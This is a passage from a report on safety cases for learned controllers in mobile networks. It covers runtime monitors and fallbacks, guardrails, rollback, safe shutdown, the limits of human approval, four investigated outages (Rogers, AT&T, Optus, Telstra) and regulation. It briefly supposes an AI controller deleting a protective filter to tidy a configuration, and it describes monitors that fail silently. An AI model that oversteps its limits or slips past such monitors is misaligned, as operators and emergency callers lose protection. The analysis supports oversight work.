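OnSlicing is the closest of these systems to Simplex. Its monitor adds up the cost so far, the predicted cost *μ* of finishing the day with the fallback, and a margin *ησ* for uncertainty in that prediction. It switches to the fallback when the total reaches the day's allowance. With an allowance of 10, a cost so far of 6, *μ* = 2 and *σ* = 1, setting *η* to 1 gives a total of 9, so the learned controller continues. Setting *η* to 2 gives a total of 10, so the fallback runs for the rest of the day.

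Prediction helped limit violations, which rose from 0.06 to 0.33 per cent when the researchers made the monitor wait until the allowance had run out. When they added large random errors to the predictions, violations rose to 1.03 per cent and resource use nearly doubled. In one run, the monitor switched only after a spike in violations had begun. A safety case that relies on such a monitor therefore needs evidence about the monitor's errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Network Slicing* (2022) reports that switching to a fallback similarly reduced violations, from up to 15 per cent to about 1 per cent.

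The shield in the 14-phone experiment first corrects allocations that break fixed rules, such as exceeding total capacity. If a risk model then predicts poor service, the shield substitutes a past action that worked in similar conditions. The controller it checks is a set of readable formulas that imitate a neural network. With the shield, this controller broke speed targets about half as often as the original network (3.6 against 7.4 per cent) but earned 78 per cent of the network's reward. The slicing runs lasted about seven hours in total, too short to reveal much about rare failures.

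Some studies use a weaker meaning of "safe". *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues, 2020) defines it as performing at least as well as a trusted baseline. If the baseline leaves a farmhouse without a signal, a controller that does the same still counts as safe. In the paper's simulation of 21 cells and 2,000 phones, an unrestricted learner began with much worse coverage than the baseline, while a shielded learner stayed close to the baseline and soon did slightly better. One of the paper's two shields chooses at random between the baseline and the learner, so if the baseline makes 90 per cent of the decisions, the learner makes the other 10 per cent with no check on individual actions.

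Learned controllers have also adjusted settings on live networks. Ericsson's *AI*, an article for the telecoms industry, describes a trial with the operator MásMóvil in Málaga, where a controller adjusted antenna tilt in 127 cells. It made eight rounds of changes in five weeks without experts filtering them. Busy-hour download speeds rose by 12 per cent. At Swisscom, a similar method cut transmission power by an average of 20 per cent while throughput rose by 5.5 per cent. The power settings came only from a digital twin, so that part of the trial didn't test a controller learning on the live network. Ericsson gives no violation rate for either operator. The trials are good evidence of better average performance, but they don't show whether any customers lost service.

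### Guardrails, rollback and alarms

Guardrails can limit the damage from unforeseen mistakes. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes AI agents that repair Microsoft's cloud network. Before an agent acts, software estimates the action's "blast radius", which covers who would be affected if it failed, whether enough backup equipment is available, and whether other work in progress could make things worse. If the estimate exceeds a set limit, the software blocks the action and refers it to an engineer. Other rules cap how often agents may act and how many devices they may change at once.

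An operator could similarly bar the energy controller from keeping carriers off at more than five sites in a district at a time. If no site serves more than 200 phones, a bad decision at those sites could directly cut off at most 1,000 phones. That claim is much easier to support than a claim that the controller will always choose the right carriers.

Malik reports that the agents resolved more than 90 per cent of well-understood incidents, acted unnecessarily in under 5 per cent of cases and caused no critical incidents. Malik doesn't state how many incidents the agents handled, so an operator can't use this record to calculate how rare a serious failure is.

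Automatic rollback deals with harm that the guardrails fail to prevent, but only after a delay. On SlicePlanner's test network, a command and its acknowledgement took less than a millisecond, but the software then waited 10 seconds for the effects to settle before keeping or reversing the change. A controller that acted every second without waiting would make ten more changes in that time, and it would be hard to tell which one caused the harm.

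The trigger for a rollback can also be wrong. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at the University of Edinburgh and AT&T Labs, warn that traffic, users' movements and the weather obscure the effect of a configuration change. A storm just after a harmless change might cause a needless rollback, and light traffic on a holiday might hide real damage. Comparing the changed cells with similar unchanged ones, as in a canary release, reduces both errors.

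Alarms for unusual behaviour warn that what the controller has learned may no longer match the network. SlicePlanner checks whether results still fit the rules it learned from past data. In the simulation, it raised an alarm when at least three of the last ten results contradicted those rules, then experimented with new settings and rebuilt the rules. On a live network, switching to the fallback before experimenting would be safer, because experiments are riskiest when the controller's rules no longer predict how the network behaves.

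Other alarms detect tampering. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) proposes that the platform regularly compare a digital fingerprint of a running xApp's memory with a trusted copy. If the two differ, the platform can revoke the xApp's control rights, block it or report it. O-RAN's security specifications don't require such checks during operation, according to *rApp/xApp Attestation* (2026). As with signed data, a match would show only that nobody had altered the program.

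### Stopping a controller safely

If the platform revokes the energy controller's rights at 3:00, the carriers it switched off stay off. An orderly shutdown that restores them might go like this:

1. The platform blocks new commands from the controller.
2. Separate software asks the base stations which carriers are off, instead of relying on the controller's records.
3. It switches carriers back on in small groups, starting with those that are a place's only coverage.
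4. Test calls confirm that service has returned.
5. A fixed schedule takes over.

This works only if commands can reach the base stations, so a timer in each base station would be a useful backup. If every command to switch off a carrier expired after 30 minutes unless the controller renewed it, coverage would return even if the controller crashed or the management connection failed.

*The OCUDU dApp Platform* (2026) applies a similar idea to applications that control a base station in real time. The conventional software stays in place, so it can take over when an application fails. The platform checks that applications are still responding, can quarantine a faulty one, and can restore an earlier version of a model while the cell is running.

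Microsoft's agents also lose authority in stages. If they fail too often on one type of incident, automatic "circuit breakers" reduce their freedom for that type. If failures rise overall, the whole system can be limited to giving advice. That limit would be harmless for the energy controller once the carriers were back on, but for agents that repair faults, it could return all the work to engineers during a major outage.

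### Can an engineer step in?

No engineer can approve the individual actions of a fast RIC loop, which takes between 10 milliseconds and 1 second. People need roughly a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and the fastest loop completes 25 cycles in that time. If an engineer needs 30 seconds to read and judge a proposal, the loop completes between 30 and 3,000 cycles in the meantime. The engineer can set limits in advance or stop the loop afterwards, but may stop it too late. Malik notes that network failures can spread within seconds, while people take minutes to hours to investigate and repair them.

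Approval is more realistic for slow controllers, depending on how many decisions they make. The table shows how long one engineer would have for each decision during a four-hour night:

| Controller | Decisions | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saving in one district | 200 | 72 seconds |
| Energy saving in fifty districts | 10,000 | 1.4 seconds |
| Fast loop with a 1-second cycle | 14,400 | 1 second |
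| Fast loop with a 10-millisecond cycle | 1,440,000 | 0.01 seconds |

One engineer working full time could just about review a single district. MásMóvil's network had eight rounds of changes in five weeks, which would have left days to review each round, though a round could affect many cells.

When engineers no longer approve each action beforehand, they have to supervise many actions at once and respond to alarms. On Malik's scale of autonomy, an engineer approves each action beforehand at one level and reviews it afterwards at the next. At that next level, the operator can no longer claim in the safety case that an engineer accepted every action, and has to show instead that someone will notice a harmful one in time.

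Holding a learning controller within limits is difficult when harmful actions are rare, because most alarms can be false. Suppose a controller takes 10,000 actions a night, of which one in 6,000 is harmful, and an alarm catches 95 per cent of harmful actions but also goes off for 1 per cent of harmless ones. Engineers would get about 100 false alarms a night and one or two real ones. After dismissing dozens of false alarms, they could easily dismiss a real one.

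### Over-trust and loss of skill

There is little evidence from network operations on how well engineers supervise AI. Ericsson says automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too readily, contributes to inadequate testing of agents, but it offers no measurements. Microsoft decides whether to give its agents more freedom based partly on how often engineers override them. A low override rate may mean that the agents are good or that the engineers have stopped checking.

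An operator can estimate how many bad plans its engineers miss by adding deliberately bad ones to the approval queue, with a guardrail to stop them from taking effect. If engineers catch 12 out of 20, they are missing about 40 per cent of bad plans. Three overrides of real plans in a month would then suggest that there were about five bad plans, two of which were approved.

Engineers' skill is even harder to judge from published work. Malik reports that engineers at Microsoft now handle fewer incidents and can concentrate on new kinds of failure, and that written playbooks preserve knowledge that only senior staff used to have. Malik doesn't measure whether engineers can still make routine repairs themselves. If software resolves nine out of ten incidents, an engineer who used to handle 50 a year handles five, and those are likely to be the hardest.

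Regular drills with the controller switched off would keep engineers in practice and provide evidence for the safety case. If the engineers restored service within 15 minutes in all 20 unannounced drills, the operator could be 95 per cent confident that they would succeed at least 86 per cent of the time in similar conditions. The drills should include night shifts, when the energy controller is most active and the fewest engineers are on duty.

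## What do investigated network failures show about automation?

The Canadian operator Rogers held emergency drills before its outage in July 2022. But according to Xona Partners, the consultancy that reviewed the outage for Canada's telecoms regulator, the drills didn't reveal that the operations centre had no backup connection or that staff had too few phones on other networks. When the core network failed, engineers couldn't reach the equipment they had to repair, and many couldn't call one another.

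Outages like this show how safeguards fail on real networks, including some safeguards that a controller's safety case would rely on. Three other outages are publicly documented in enough detail to compare with it. The FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024) covers the first. In the second, in September 2025, many customers of the Australian operator Optus couldn't reach Triple Zero (000), the national emergency number. Kerry Schott led an independent review, and TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, has republished a detailed account of the review from the trade newsletter CommsDay. The third was an outage at Telstra, another Australian operator, in July 2026. The following week, its chief executive, Vicki Brady, described the sequence of events in *Triple Zero Senate Inquiry, opening statement from Vicki Brady*.

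| Outage | Trigger | Duration | People affected | Emergency calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers, July 2022 | Staff deleted a filter on routing data | About 26 hours | More than 12 million customers | Many failed; the number is confidential |
| AT&T, February 2024 | An employee installed misconfigured equipment | At least 12 hours | Users of more than 125 million devices | More than 25,000 failed |
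| Optus, September 2025 | Engineers locked a gateway without diverting its traffic | About 14 hours | Emergency callers in three states and the Northern Territory | 455 of 605 callers never connected |
| Telstra, July 2026 | A timing server restarted with the wrong date | About 13 hours, and longer for some emergency calls | Up to 45 per cent of calls and data sessions | 611 met an error; 59,321 connected |

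All four began with planned work between midnight and 5:00, when the energy controller would also be making most of its changes.

### How past success lowered the risk rating

Rogers was upgrading its core network in seven phases. A filter on its distribution routers, which collect traffic from the access networks, limited the routing information they passed to the core routers. In the sixth phase, staff deleted the filter to tidy up the configuration. The distribution routers then sent more routes than the core routers could process, and the core routers crashed within minutes.

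Rogers' own process could have stopped this change. Xona Partners found that Rogers had rated the initial change "High" risk and later ones "Medium", but its risk algorithm lowered the sixth phase to "Low" because earlier changes had succeeded. At that level, the change didn't need extra scrutiny, senior approval or a laboratory test.

Five successful changes are weak evidence that a sixth change of the same kind will succeed. With 95 per cent confidence, they rule out only failure rates above 45 per cent. They are even weaker evidence if the sixth change removes a protection that was in place during the first five.

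Optus made a similar mistake with a firewall upgrade. According to CommsDay, none of the six earlier upgrades in the programme had involved isolating the equipment or locking a gateway. This time an Optus engineer chose isolation "to err on the side of caution". Isolation is safe only if engineers first divert the traffic, and they didn't. Nokia, the contractor doing the work, rated the change as urgent but with "no impact", so the change bypassed a deeper engineering review and scrutiny by a senior board.

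NGMN's reputation scores and 3GPP's "ultimate trust" could lead to the same error, because both can relax checks on a controller with a good record. An operator could instead rate each action by the worst harm it might do, so that switching off a village's only carrier would remain high-risk even if the controller had done it safely on a thousand nights.

Rogers has since replaced its algorithm. Xona Partners concluded that the new one would have rated the change that caused the outage "High", but that it was complex and would have to be used before anyone could tell how well it worked. The new algorithm lowers a change's risk rating if the change has passed laboratory tests. That is reasonable if the laboratory resembles the live network, but otherwise the algorithm could again rate risky changes too low.

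### How reviews and approvals failed

AT&T required a colleague to review changes like the one that caused its outage. FCC staff found that nobody had reviewed that change, but a second employee was still able to load it. AT&T has since adopted procedures that prevent maintenance from starting until someone confirms that the required reviews are complete.

A controller's safety case should also distinguish between a rule that requires approval and a mechanism that enforces it. If the energy controller needs an engineer's permission to switch off a carrier, the software that carries out its commands should refuse to switch one off without that permission. The operator can test this by submitting unapproved commands.

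At Optus, three peer reviews missed a mistake in Nokia's plan. Nokia's engineers had chosen a 2022 procedure that didn't automatically divert traffic before locking a gateway, although engineers had used a newer one at the same exchange weeks earlier. In its change request, Optus told Nokia to lock the gateway but didn't clearly specify diversion, so a reviewer who compared the plan with the request might have found nothing wrong. Reviewers of a controller's plan would have the same difficulty if they saw only the intent and it didn't mention the village.

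Nokia also told Optus that the work would go ahead that night, and proceeded without receiving a reply. A closed loop does the same if it continues past a pause point without a reply.

Telstra's staff followed the correct procedure, but the procedure didn't describe how the equipment would behave. They were dealing with a backup power fault in a server that keeps parts of the mobile network synchronised. When they restarted the server, its GPS card began sending a date in 2006, according to Michael West Media's *Audit identifies cause of Telstra's nationwide outage* (2026). Brady told senators that engineers had earlier changed the equipment's design to fix another fault, and nobody had properly documented the change. Telstra also hadn't installed a software update for the card.

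Country News reports in *Warnings ignored over $30k part that crippled Telstra* that the supplier had warned Telstra about the problem in November 2020 and again in January 2026. Newell and Rolfe report in *Telstra CEO reveals additional eight emergency calls were missed* that the external investigators also found that too few engineers supported the timing system and that they had too little expertise.

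A digital twin built from Telstra's records could have contained the same omission and forecast a normal restart. Restarting a spare unit with the same hardware and software would have been a better test. Operators can't do this for every component, but they could start with those that send data to the whole network.

### When automatic protection spreads the harm

AT&T's misconfigured equipment went live at 2:42. Other equipment passed the error on, and the network entered "protect mode", which disconnected every device from voice and 5G data services at 2:45. Protect mode was ordinary automation, designed to keep errors from spreading. It worked as intended, but the result was a national outage caused by one faulty element.

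The FCC's staff found that a suitable control on the next network element would have prevented the outage. AT&T searched its network for other elements without that control and added it within 48 hours. The FCC's report doesn't establish how much damage the error would have done without protect mode, so it doesn't show that AT&T should have had no automatic protection.

Rogers' outage shows the danger of too little protection. Xona Partners concluded that limiting how many routes each core router would accept could have prevented the failure. The findings of both investigations therefore support placing protection close to the fault. For the energy controller, that might mean a separate limit at each site on how many carriers can be switched off, with a network-wide shutdown only as a last resort.

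AT&T took nearly two hours to reverse the change, but restoring full service took at least 12 hours because millions of phones tried to register at once and overloaded the registration systems. Some 911 calls were still failing in the afternoon. Rogers avoided the same problem by reconnecting phones gradually, which it had learned to do from its previous outage in April 2021.

Recovery after a rollback can therefore take far longer than it did in a small trial. Suppose the core can register 50 phones a second. If a controller's mistake disconnects one district with 10,000 phones, they can all register again in a little over three minutes. If the same mistake disconnects fifty such districts that share the core, registration takes nearly three hours, even if every carrier comes back at once. Phones that fail to register and try again would make it slower.

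Telstra's wrong date shows another way automatic protection could fail. If base stations use calendar dates to time the expiry of switch-off commands and the clock jumps back from 2026 to 2006, a command due to expire at 3:30 would stay in force for another 20 years. The timers should count elapsed time on the base station itself, and the operator should test them with a false date. A base station could also reject any new date that differs from its last one by years.

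### Why phones stayed on networks that could not connect them

A phone that can't use its own network should try another one for an emergency call. This often fails when the base stations keep transmitting after part of the network behind them has broken.

Because the radio network kept working during the Rogers outage, many phones stayed connected to it and didn't look for another network. Some 911 calls got through on Rogers' older 2G and 3G equipment when the core was intermittently available, and Rogers said some newer phones switched networks by themselves. During the AT&T outage, phones could reach 911 if they attached to another company's tower but not if they attached to an AT&T tower, even though many of those on AT&T towers would have been in "SOS" mode, which is meant to allow emergency calls.

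Optus appears to have unintentionally made phones less likely to reach another network during the outage by shortening a timer that governs how long a phone keeps trying. According to CommsDay, regulators had been concerned that some Google phones couldn't reconnect to Triple Zero after a failed call. Optus therefore cut the timer from the industry norm of up to 600 seconds to 10 seconds so that phones would retry sooner.

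Only 66 of the 605 callers reached another network, and 84 more found another route within Optus. Even a successful switch could take 40 to 60 seconds. iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on* reports that the review suggested few people in an emergency would wait that long. Switching between networks worked better during Telstra's outage, when Brady said the TPG and Optus networks carried about 3,200 more Triple Zero calls from Telstra customers than usual.

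These failures complicate the choice of a fallback for the energy controller. Turning every carrier on is sensible when the core works, but during a core failure it could keep more phones attached to a network that can't connect their calls. The operator might therefore want base stations to stop accepting phones after losing their connection to the core for a set time, so that the phones look for another network.

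That rule wouldn't help a village with no other network, and a brief fault could push large numbers of phones onto a neighbouring operator. Xona Partners couldn't tell whether Canada's other networks had the capacity to carry even voice and 911 calls for Rogers' mobile subscribers, who numbered more than 10 million. The operator would need to test the rule with many kinds of phone, because Apple and Samsung devices behaved differently in the laboratory tests that Schott cited.

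### When engineers cannot reach the network

Rogers' engineers normally repaired equipment through a management network that depended on the core network. When the core crashed, they lost remote access to the routers and their error logs. The company had to send technicians to the sites, along with SIM cards from other operators so that staff could talk to each other. Rogers took about 14 hours to identify the cause.

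The lack of connections also delayed warnings to others. Rogers took almost four hours to warn the companies that run Canada's 911 networks, and said this was because its operations centre had been cut off.

An override console or kill-switch for a controller could fail in the same way. If the energy controller switched off equipment that carries its own management traffic, an engineer's "stop" command couldn't reach it. A safety case should therefore include a drill in which engineers stop the controller and restore service with the core disconnected, using only their backup connections. Rogers has since built a separate management network and bought backup links from other companies.

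Rogers' engineers also had trouble finding the cause because staff had made several changes during the same maintenance window. The incident team identified two of these changes as possible causes. It initially concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, although the fault was in the distribution routers that were flooding them.

A controller would make this search much harder. Suppose one makes 200 adjustments before a fault appears, and engineers need five minutes to undo an adjustment and check the result. Checking them one by one could take almost 17 hours. If a single adjustment is responsible, engineers could find it in eight steps, or 40 minutes, by undoing half of the remaining suspects at each step. Restoring the whole configuration from before the adjustments would avoid the search, provided nothing else now depends on the new settings. Each method needs a complete record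 of changes that engineers can still read during an outage.

Routers can also automatically undo a change if the engineer who made it loses contact before confirming it. Rogers hadn't configured this on its core or distribution routers. Xona Partners recommended automatic rollback but found it unclear whether this would have helped with the distribution routers in this case.

### Warnings that did not lead to action

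Optus had information about its failure almost from the start. CommsDay's account includes this sequence for 18 September:

1. Shortly after midnight, engineers locked the gateway. Ordinary calls soon moved to other gateways, but most emergency calls failed.
2. Within minutes, an alert appeared. Nokia's staff dismissed it as a result of the planned work. Another followed about half an hour later.
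3. Checks after the work showed call failures rising, but nobody noticed the anomaly.
4. From 10:13, five customers reported that they couldn't reach Triple Zero. Call-centre staff followed a script about immediate danger and didn't escalate any of the reports.
5. At 1:31 pm, the South Australian ambulance service contacted Optus, which then tested emergency calls.
6. At 2:20 pm, Optus told Nokia to unlock the gateway, and service returned within minutes.

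The repair was quick once somebody understood the problem, but detection took more than 13 hours. A rollback that takes minutes would therefore have been weak evidence of safety.

Optus monitored Triple Zero calls with national totals, which hid failures in individual states. Telstra, which receives Triple Zero calls from all networks, saw nothing unusual either. According to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*, Telstra said 66 extra calls on other networks over 14 hours (fewer than five an hour across several states) were too few to notice.

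In the Rogers review, Xona Partners advised operators to suppress unnecessary alarms automatically during each type of change, so that staff can concentrate on important ones. This would help during a flood of alarms, but it could also hide an alert like the dismissed one. An alert that looks like an expected result of the work may be the only sign that the work has gone wrong. An operator could exempt alerts connected with emergency calls from suppression, and require a successful test call before closing each one.

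A few successful test calls are not enough to rule out a fault that affects only some calls. Telstra's test calls to Triple Zero worked on the morning of its outage. That afternoon, further investigation found a related fault that affected some emergency calls until 10:38 the next day. About 1 per cent of the Triple Zero calls that Brady counted encountered the error. If each test call had the same chance of failing, ten calls would all succeed about 90 per cent of the time. Telstra would have needed about 290 calls for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. The real failures may have been concentrated among certain phones or places, in which case the choice of test calls would matter as much as their number.

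### Human error, ordinary automation and AI

None of these accounts attributes a harmful decision to an AI controller. People made the decisive changes, and conventional software then carried out fixed instructions that made matters worse:

| Outage | What people did | What ordinary automation did |
|---|---|---|
| Rogers | Deleted the filter and left out overload protection | Lowered the risk rating and flooded the core with routes |
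| AT&T | Misconfigured the equipment and loaded it without review | Passed on the error and disconnected every device |
| Optus | Chose the wrong procedure and dismissed alerts | Left many phones unable to reach another network |
| Telstra | Failed to document a design change or install an update | Spread the wrong date through the network |

Citing these cases as failures of AI would be misleading, and so would citing them as proof that AI controllers are safer than people, since the investigators didn't compare the two. A controller might have avoided some of the mistakes. For example, it wouldn't have skipped a meeting, as some Optus engineers did. But it could have deleted the Rogers filter for the same reason people did, if its goal was a tidy configuration and its risk check rated changes as less risky after earlier ones succeeded.

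Rogers responded to its outage partly by automating more of its change process. The reviewers, Xona Partners, advised it to keep auditing the new tools in case errors in the tools or poor data caused more outages.

### What the public record can hide

We can't tell from four outages how often AI controllers cause harm, and a controller could cause a serious failure without the public learning of its role. Many failures are too small to require a report. Under the rules the FCC describes, a US mobile operator has to report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects 900,000 "user minutes", the number of users multiplied by the length of the outage. Other outages must be reported too, such as those that may affect a 911 call centre. But on the user-minute test, a village with 200 phones would have to lose service for 75 hours before the operator had to report it, and a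 district with 10,000 phones could lose service for 89 minutes without a report. If the energy controller cut off the village for four hours every night, each night would count for only 48,000 user minutes.

Even when an operator files a report, the FCC presumes it is confidential, to protect sensitive information about networks. The public learned the details of the AT&T outage because the FCC investigated and published its findings. In Canada, Rogers designated parts of the Xona Partners review as confidential, and the CRTC's *Staff Letter addressed to the Distribution list* (2024) addresses a 2024 request to disclose them. The version published in November 2024 still omits the share of 911 calls that connected, much of the technical explanation, and the details of the new risk algorithm.

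The usual categories of cause could also hide an AI system's role in an outage. The FCC's examples of causes for outages in good weather are configuration errors, equipment failures and software bugs. If an AI agent drafted a faulty configuration and an engineer approved it without reading it closely, "configuration error" and "inadequate review" would both be accurate, but neither would show that software had drafted the configuration.

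How investigators review a failure also affects what they conclude about automation. *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post about Schott's review, notes that the review lists ten mistakes by engineers, and contrasts this with the "blameless" reviews that technology companies at least claim to favour. A review organised around who broke which procedure might record an agent's bad plan as a mistake by the person who accepted it. To prevent this, an operator's logs should show who or what proposed each change, who approved it and what information that person saw.

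The companies involved also supply much of the evidence. Optus commissioned Schott's review, and Telstra engaged Technology Audit Partners, which wrote the *Findings Report on the July 8th Telstra Outage* (2026). Hochstein's *Thoughts on the July 8th Telestra outage report* (2026) found that the Telstra report often lacked details needed to understand what had happened. Hochstein filled some of the gaps with other sources and best guesses.

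Early figures are particularly unreliable. An earlier Optus outage, in November 2023, affected an estimated 10.2 million subscribers. Optus first said that 229 Triple Zero calls had failed, then raised the figure to at least 2,697 in January 2024, according to the Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*. For the September 2025 outage, Optus first reported up to 10 failed calls to the government. James Chisholm, a senior official in the communications department, later put the number at more than 600 in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* and said the failure was linked to three deaths.

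Later figures don't all count the same thing. The 605 in the Optus case are callers' phone numbers, and 150 of those callers eventually connected, so not all 605 failed to get through. ACMA (2026), Australia's communications regulator, alleges that Optus breached its emergency-call obligations on 1,005 occasions, but the court has not yet decided the case. In September 2026, Telstra also revised the start time of its July outage from 3:38 to 2:50, after establishing when the server had begun sending out the wrong time.

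An operator that uses its own incident count in a safety case should therefore explain how it counts failed emergency calls and how long it waits for corrections. Optus's first figure in 2023 left out 11 of every 12 failed calls. With the same undercount, a trial with one recorded failure might have had 12.

### Which safety claims would have failed

Each claim below would have seemed reasonable before the outage. The last column gives a test that could have exposed the problem.

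| What happened | Claim it would have defeated | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Rogers' algorithm rated a dangerous change "Low" | Dangerous changes always receive extra checks | Run the algorithm on changes known to be dangerous |
| Rogers' core routers accepted too many routes | One configuration error cannot bring down the core | Flood a laboratory copy with routes |
| Rogers' engineers lost access to the routers | Engineers can always stop and repair the system | Hold a drill with the core disconnected |
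| AT&T staff loaded an unreviewed change | No change goes live without approval | Try to load one without approval |
| AT&T's protect mode disconnected every device | Automatic protection limits the damage | Introduce a fault into a realistic test network |
| AT&T's phones overloaded the registration systems | Rollback quickly restores service | Simulate every phone returning at once |
| Three reviews missed Optus's faulty plan | Reviewers catch dangerous plans | Add faulty plans to the review queue |
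| Optus missed failed emergency calls for 13 hours | Monitoring quickly detects failed emergency calls | Simulate a failure in one state |
| Optus callers could not switch networks | Emergency callers can use another network | Test many phone models with the gateway locked |
| Telstra's records omitted a design change | The operator knows how its equipment will behave | Restart an identical spare unit |
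| Telstra's network accepted a date in 2006 | One faulty source cannot mislead the whole network | Send a false date to a test network |

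## What must operators prove to regulators?

The main AI and telecoms laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia don't expressly require a safety case for a network controller. Regulators mostly ask for security measures, records and reports after an outage. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring an argument in advance, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, and it's unclear whether an energy-saving controller is one.

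### Is a network controller high-risk under the AI Act?

The Act's high-risk categories include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. A controller must meet two conditions to fall into this category.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat public telecoms networks as critical digital infrastructure, but only if a member state has formally identified the operator as a "critical entity". An operator doesn't have to tell its suppliers that it has this status. The Commission suggests that the operator can instead require compliance with the high-risk rules in its contracts with them.

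The second condition is that the controller is a safety component. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, gives two ways to qualify:

- The component's intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

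The amendment excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation, unless the system's failure would endanger health and safety.

The energy controller's purpose is to save electricity, so it doesn't qualify in the first way. It might qualify in the second, because a mistake could leave someone at the farmhouse unable to call an ambulance. A controller that steers traffic between cells might also qualify in the second way if it could overload the only cell that serves a village.

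The Commission's draft, published in May 2026 before the amendment became law, suggests the opposite. Under the draft, a component counts as a safety component only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, as a fire-alarm controller in a data centre does. The draft's examples of AI that is not high-risk include systems that optimise a network or predict its load.

The draft's road-traffic examples are harder to reconcile with this. Under the draft, a system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, but software that only analyses traffic is not. The Commission lists obstructing ambulances among the possible harms of a similar road controller. An energy controller also acts on what it measures, and its mistakes could stop people from calling an ambulance.

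*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the category as a narrow gateway. The Commission plans to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The guidelines won't be law, but authorities will start from them. Until the question is settled, an operator that classifies its energy controller as low-risk should write down why a failure couldn't cut off anyone's last route to the emergency services. An operator that can't explain this has a safety problem as well as a legal one.

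A high-risk controller remains high-risk even if an engineer must approve its decisions, because the Commission looks at what the system is for. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't change the classification either, if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

The definition could also discourage a useful safeguard. A learned monitor designed to protect emergency calls has a safety purpose, so it fits the amended definition more clearly than the energy controller it supervises. An operator that adds the monitor might take on more legal duties than one that doesn't. A monitor that only follows rules written by people would usually avoid this, because the Act doesn't generally treat such software as AI.

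### What the high-risk rules would require

The amendment postponed the duties for listed uses, including critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in certain regulated products start on 2 August 2028. These products include radio equipment, but exclude any product that needs an outside assessment only because of risks, such as radio interference, that don't affect health and safety.

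A controller that enters service before 2 December 2027 is exempt unless its design changes significantly after that date. An operator could therefore switch on a controller in November 2027 and keep it outside the rules for years. A learning controller could lose the exemption when it is retrained, if retraining counts as a significant change.

Most of the duties fall on the "provider", which is usually the supplier, or the operator if it builds the controller itself. Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must:

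- manage risks throughout the system's life and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable
- use training, validation and test data that meet quality criteria
- test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance
- build in event logs and ways for people to oversee the system
- achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- prepare technical documentation

An operator that buys the system must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months.

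Under the amended text, the documentation must "demonstrate" compliance and give authorities clear and comprehensive information to assess it. Together with the judgement about remaining risk, this requirement is fairly close to a safety case. The energy controller's provider would have to explain what risk remains for people who might lose coverage, and why it is acceptable.

However, providers of AI for critical infrastructure assess their own compliance, so no outside body has to challenge the explanation before the controller goes live. The operator would still need its own argument about how the controller interacts with other suppliers' controllers.

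### Security law and outage reports

The EU's network-security directive, NIS2, and the UK's telecoms security law cover accidents as well as attacks. Their definitions of an incident are broad enough to include an outage caused by the operator's own software. The US rules below are those in force during AT&T's February 2024 outage.

| Regime | Duties before an outage | Duties after an outage |
|---|---|---|
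| EU: NIS2 Directive (2022) | Manage security risks and assess whether the measures work | Warn the authorities within 24 hours, report within 72 hours and send a final report within a further month |
| UK: Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 and regulations of 2022 | Reduce risks, run tests and write a risk assessment at least once a year | Tell the regulator, Ofcom, about significant incidents as soon as reasonably practicable |
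| US: FCC rules | Certify the reliability of systems that deliver 911 calls every year | Notify the FCC within two hours, send a first report within three days and a final one within 30 days |

The UK regime comes closest to requiring an argument. Operators must assess their risks every year, and Ofcom can require them to explain why they have departed from the government's code of practice. But an operator could assess its whole network without making a specific claim about any controller.

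The US certification applies to companies that deliver 911 calls to emergency call centres, and it covers matters such as backup power and separate circuits. An energy controller could switch off a village's only carrier without affecting any of these.

Outage reports are useful in a safety case because they reveal failures that the operator didn't expect. But punctual reports are not evidence that the operator detects failures quickly, because the EU and US deadlines run from when the operator learns of the problem. If a controller cuts off emergency calls at midnight and nobody notices until 1:00 pm, the operator can still meet the FCC's two-hour deadline by reporting at 2:30 pm.

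### Australia's rules after the Optus outages

Australia has gone further than the other regimes in regulating how networks behave during an outage. ACMA's *Telecommunications (Emergency Call Service) Determination 2019* (2019), as amended from 1 November 2025, contains these duties:

- A base station that loses all connection to the core and can't carry emergency calls must "wilt", which means that it stops serving phones so that they look for another network.
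- During a large outage, the operator must take all reasonable steps to avoid impeding phones that try to switch networks.
- Operators must take reasonable steps to test emergency calls, both on their own network and through another one.
- While an outage affects emergency calls, the operator must update the emergency services and authorities at least every six hours on the first day, then daily.
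- Within 45 days of restoring service after a major outage, it must report the cause, the failed emergency calls it can identify and a plan to prevent similar outages.

The wilting rule makes a sensible fallback a legal duty, but it probably wouldn't have helped in the Optus outage of September 2025. The base stations evidently hadn't lost all connection to the core, since ordinary calls soon moved to other gateways.

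Testing could have caught that fault. But "reasonable steps" doesn't specify how many test calls to make, or how often, so a few calls from one city might satisfy the rule. The useful test for the energy controller is an emergency call from the village at 3 a.m., with the night-time settings active.

Only a major outage requires a 45-day report. To qualify, an outage must last more than 60 minutes and affect either at least 100,000 services or all of an operator's services in a state or territory. An outage limited to one village wouldn't require this report, however long it lasted.

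Operators must also send ACMA a plan at least six months before any change to their operations or networks that will "fundamentally and adversely" affect how the network carries emergency calls. An operator that believes its new controller is harmless therefore has no reason to submit a plan. A safety case should also look for harm that the operator doesn't expect.

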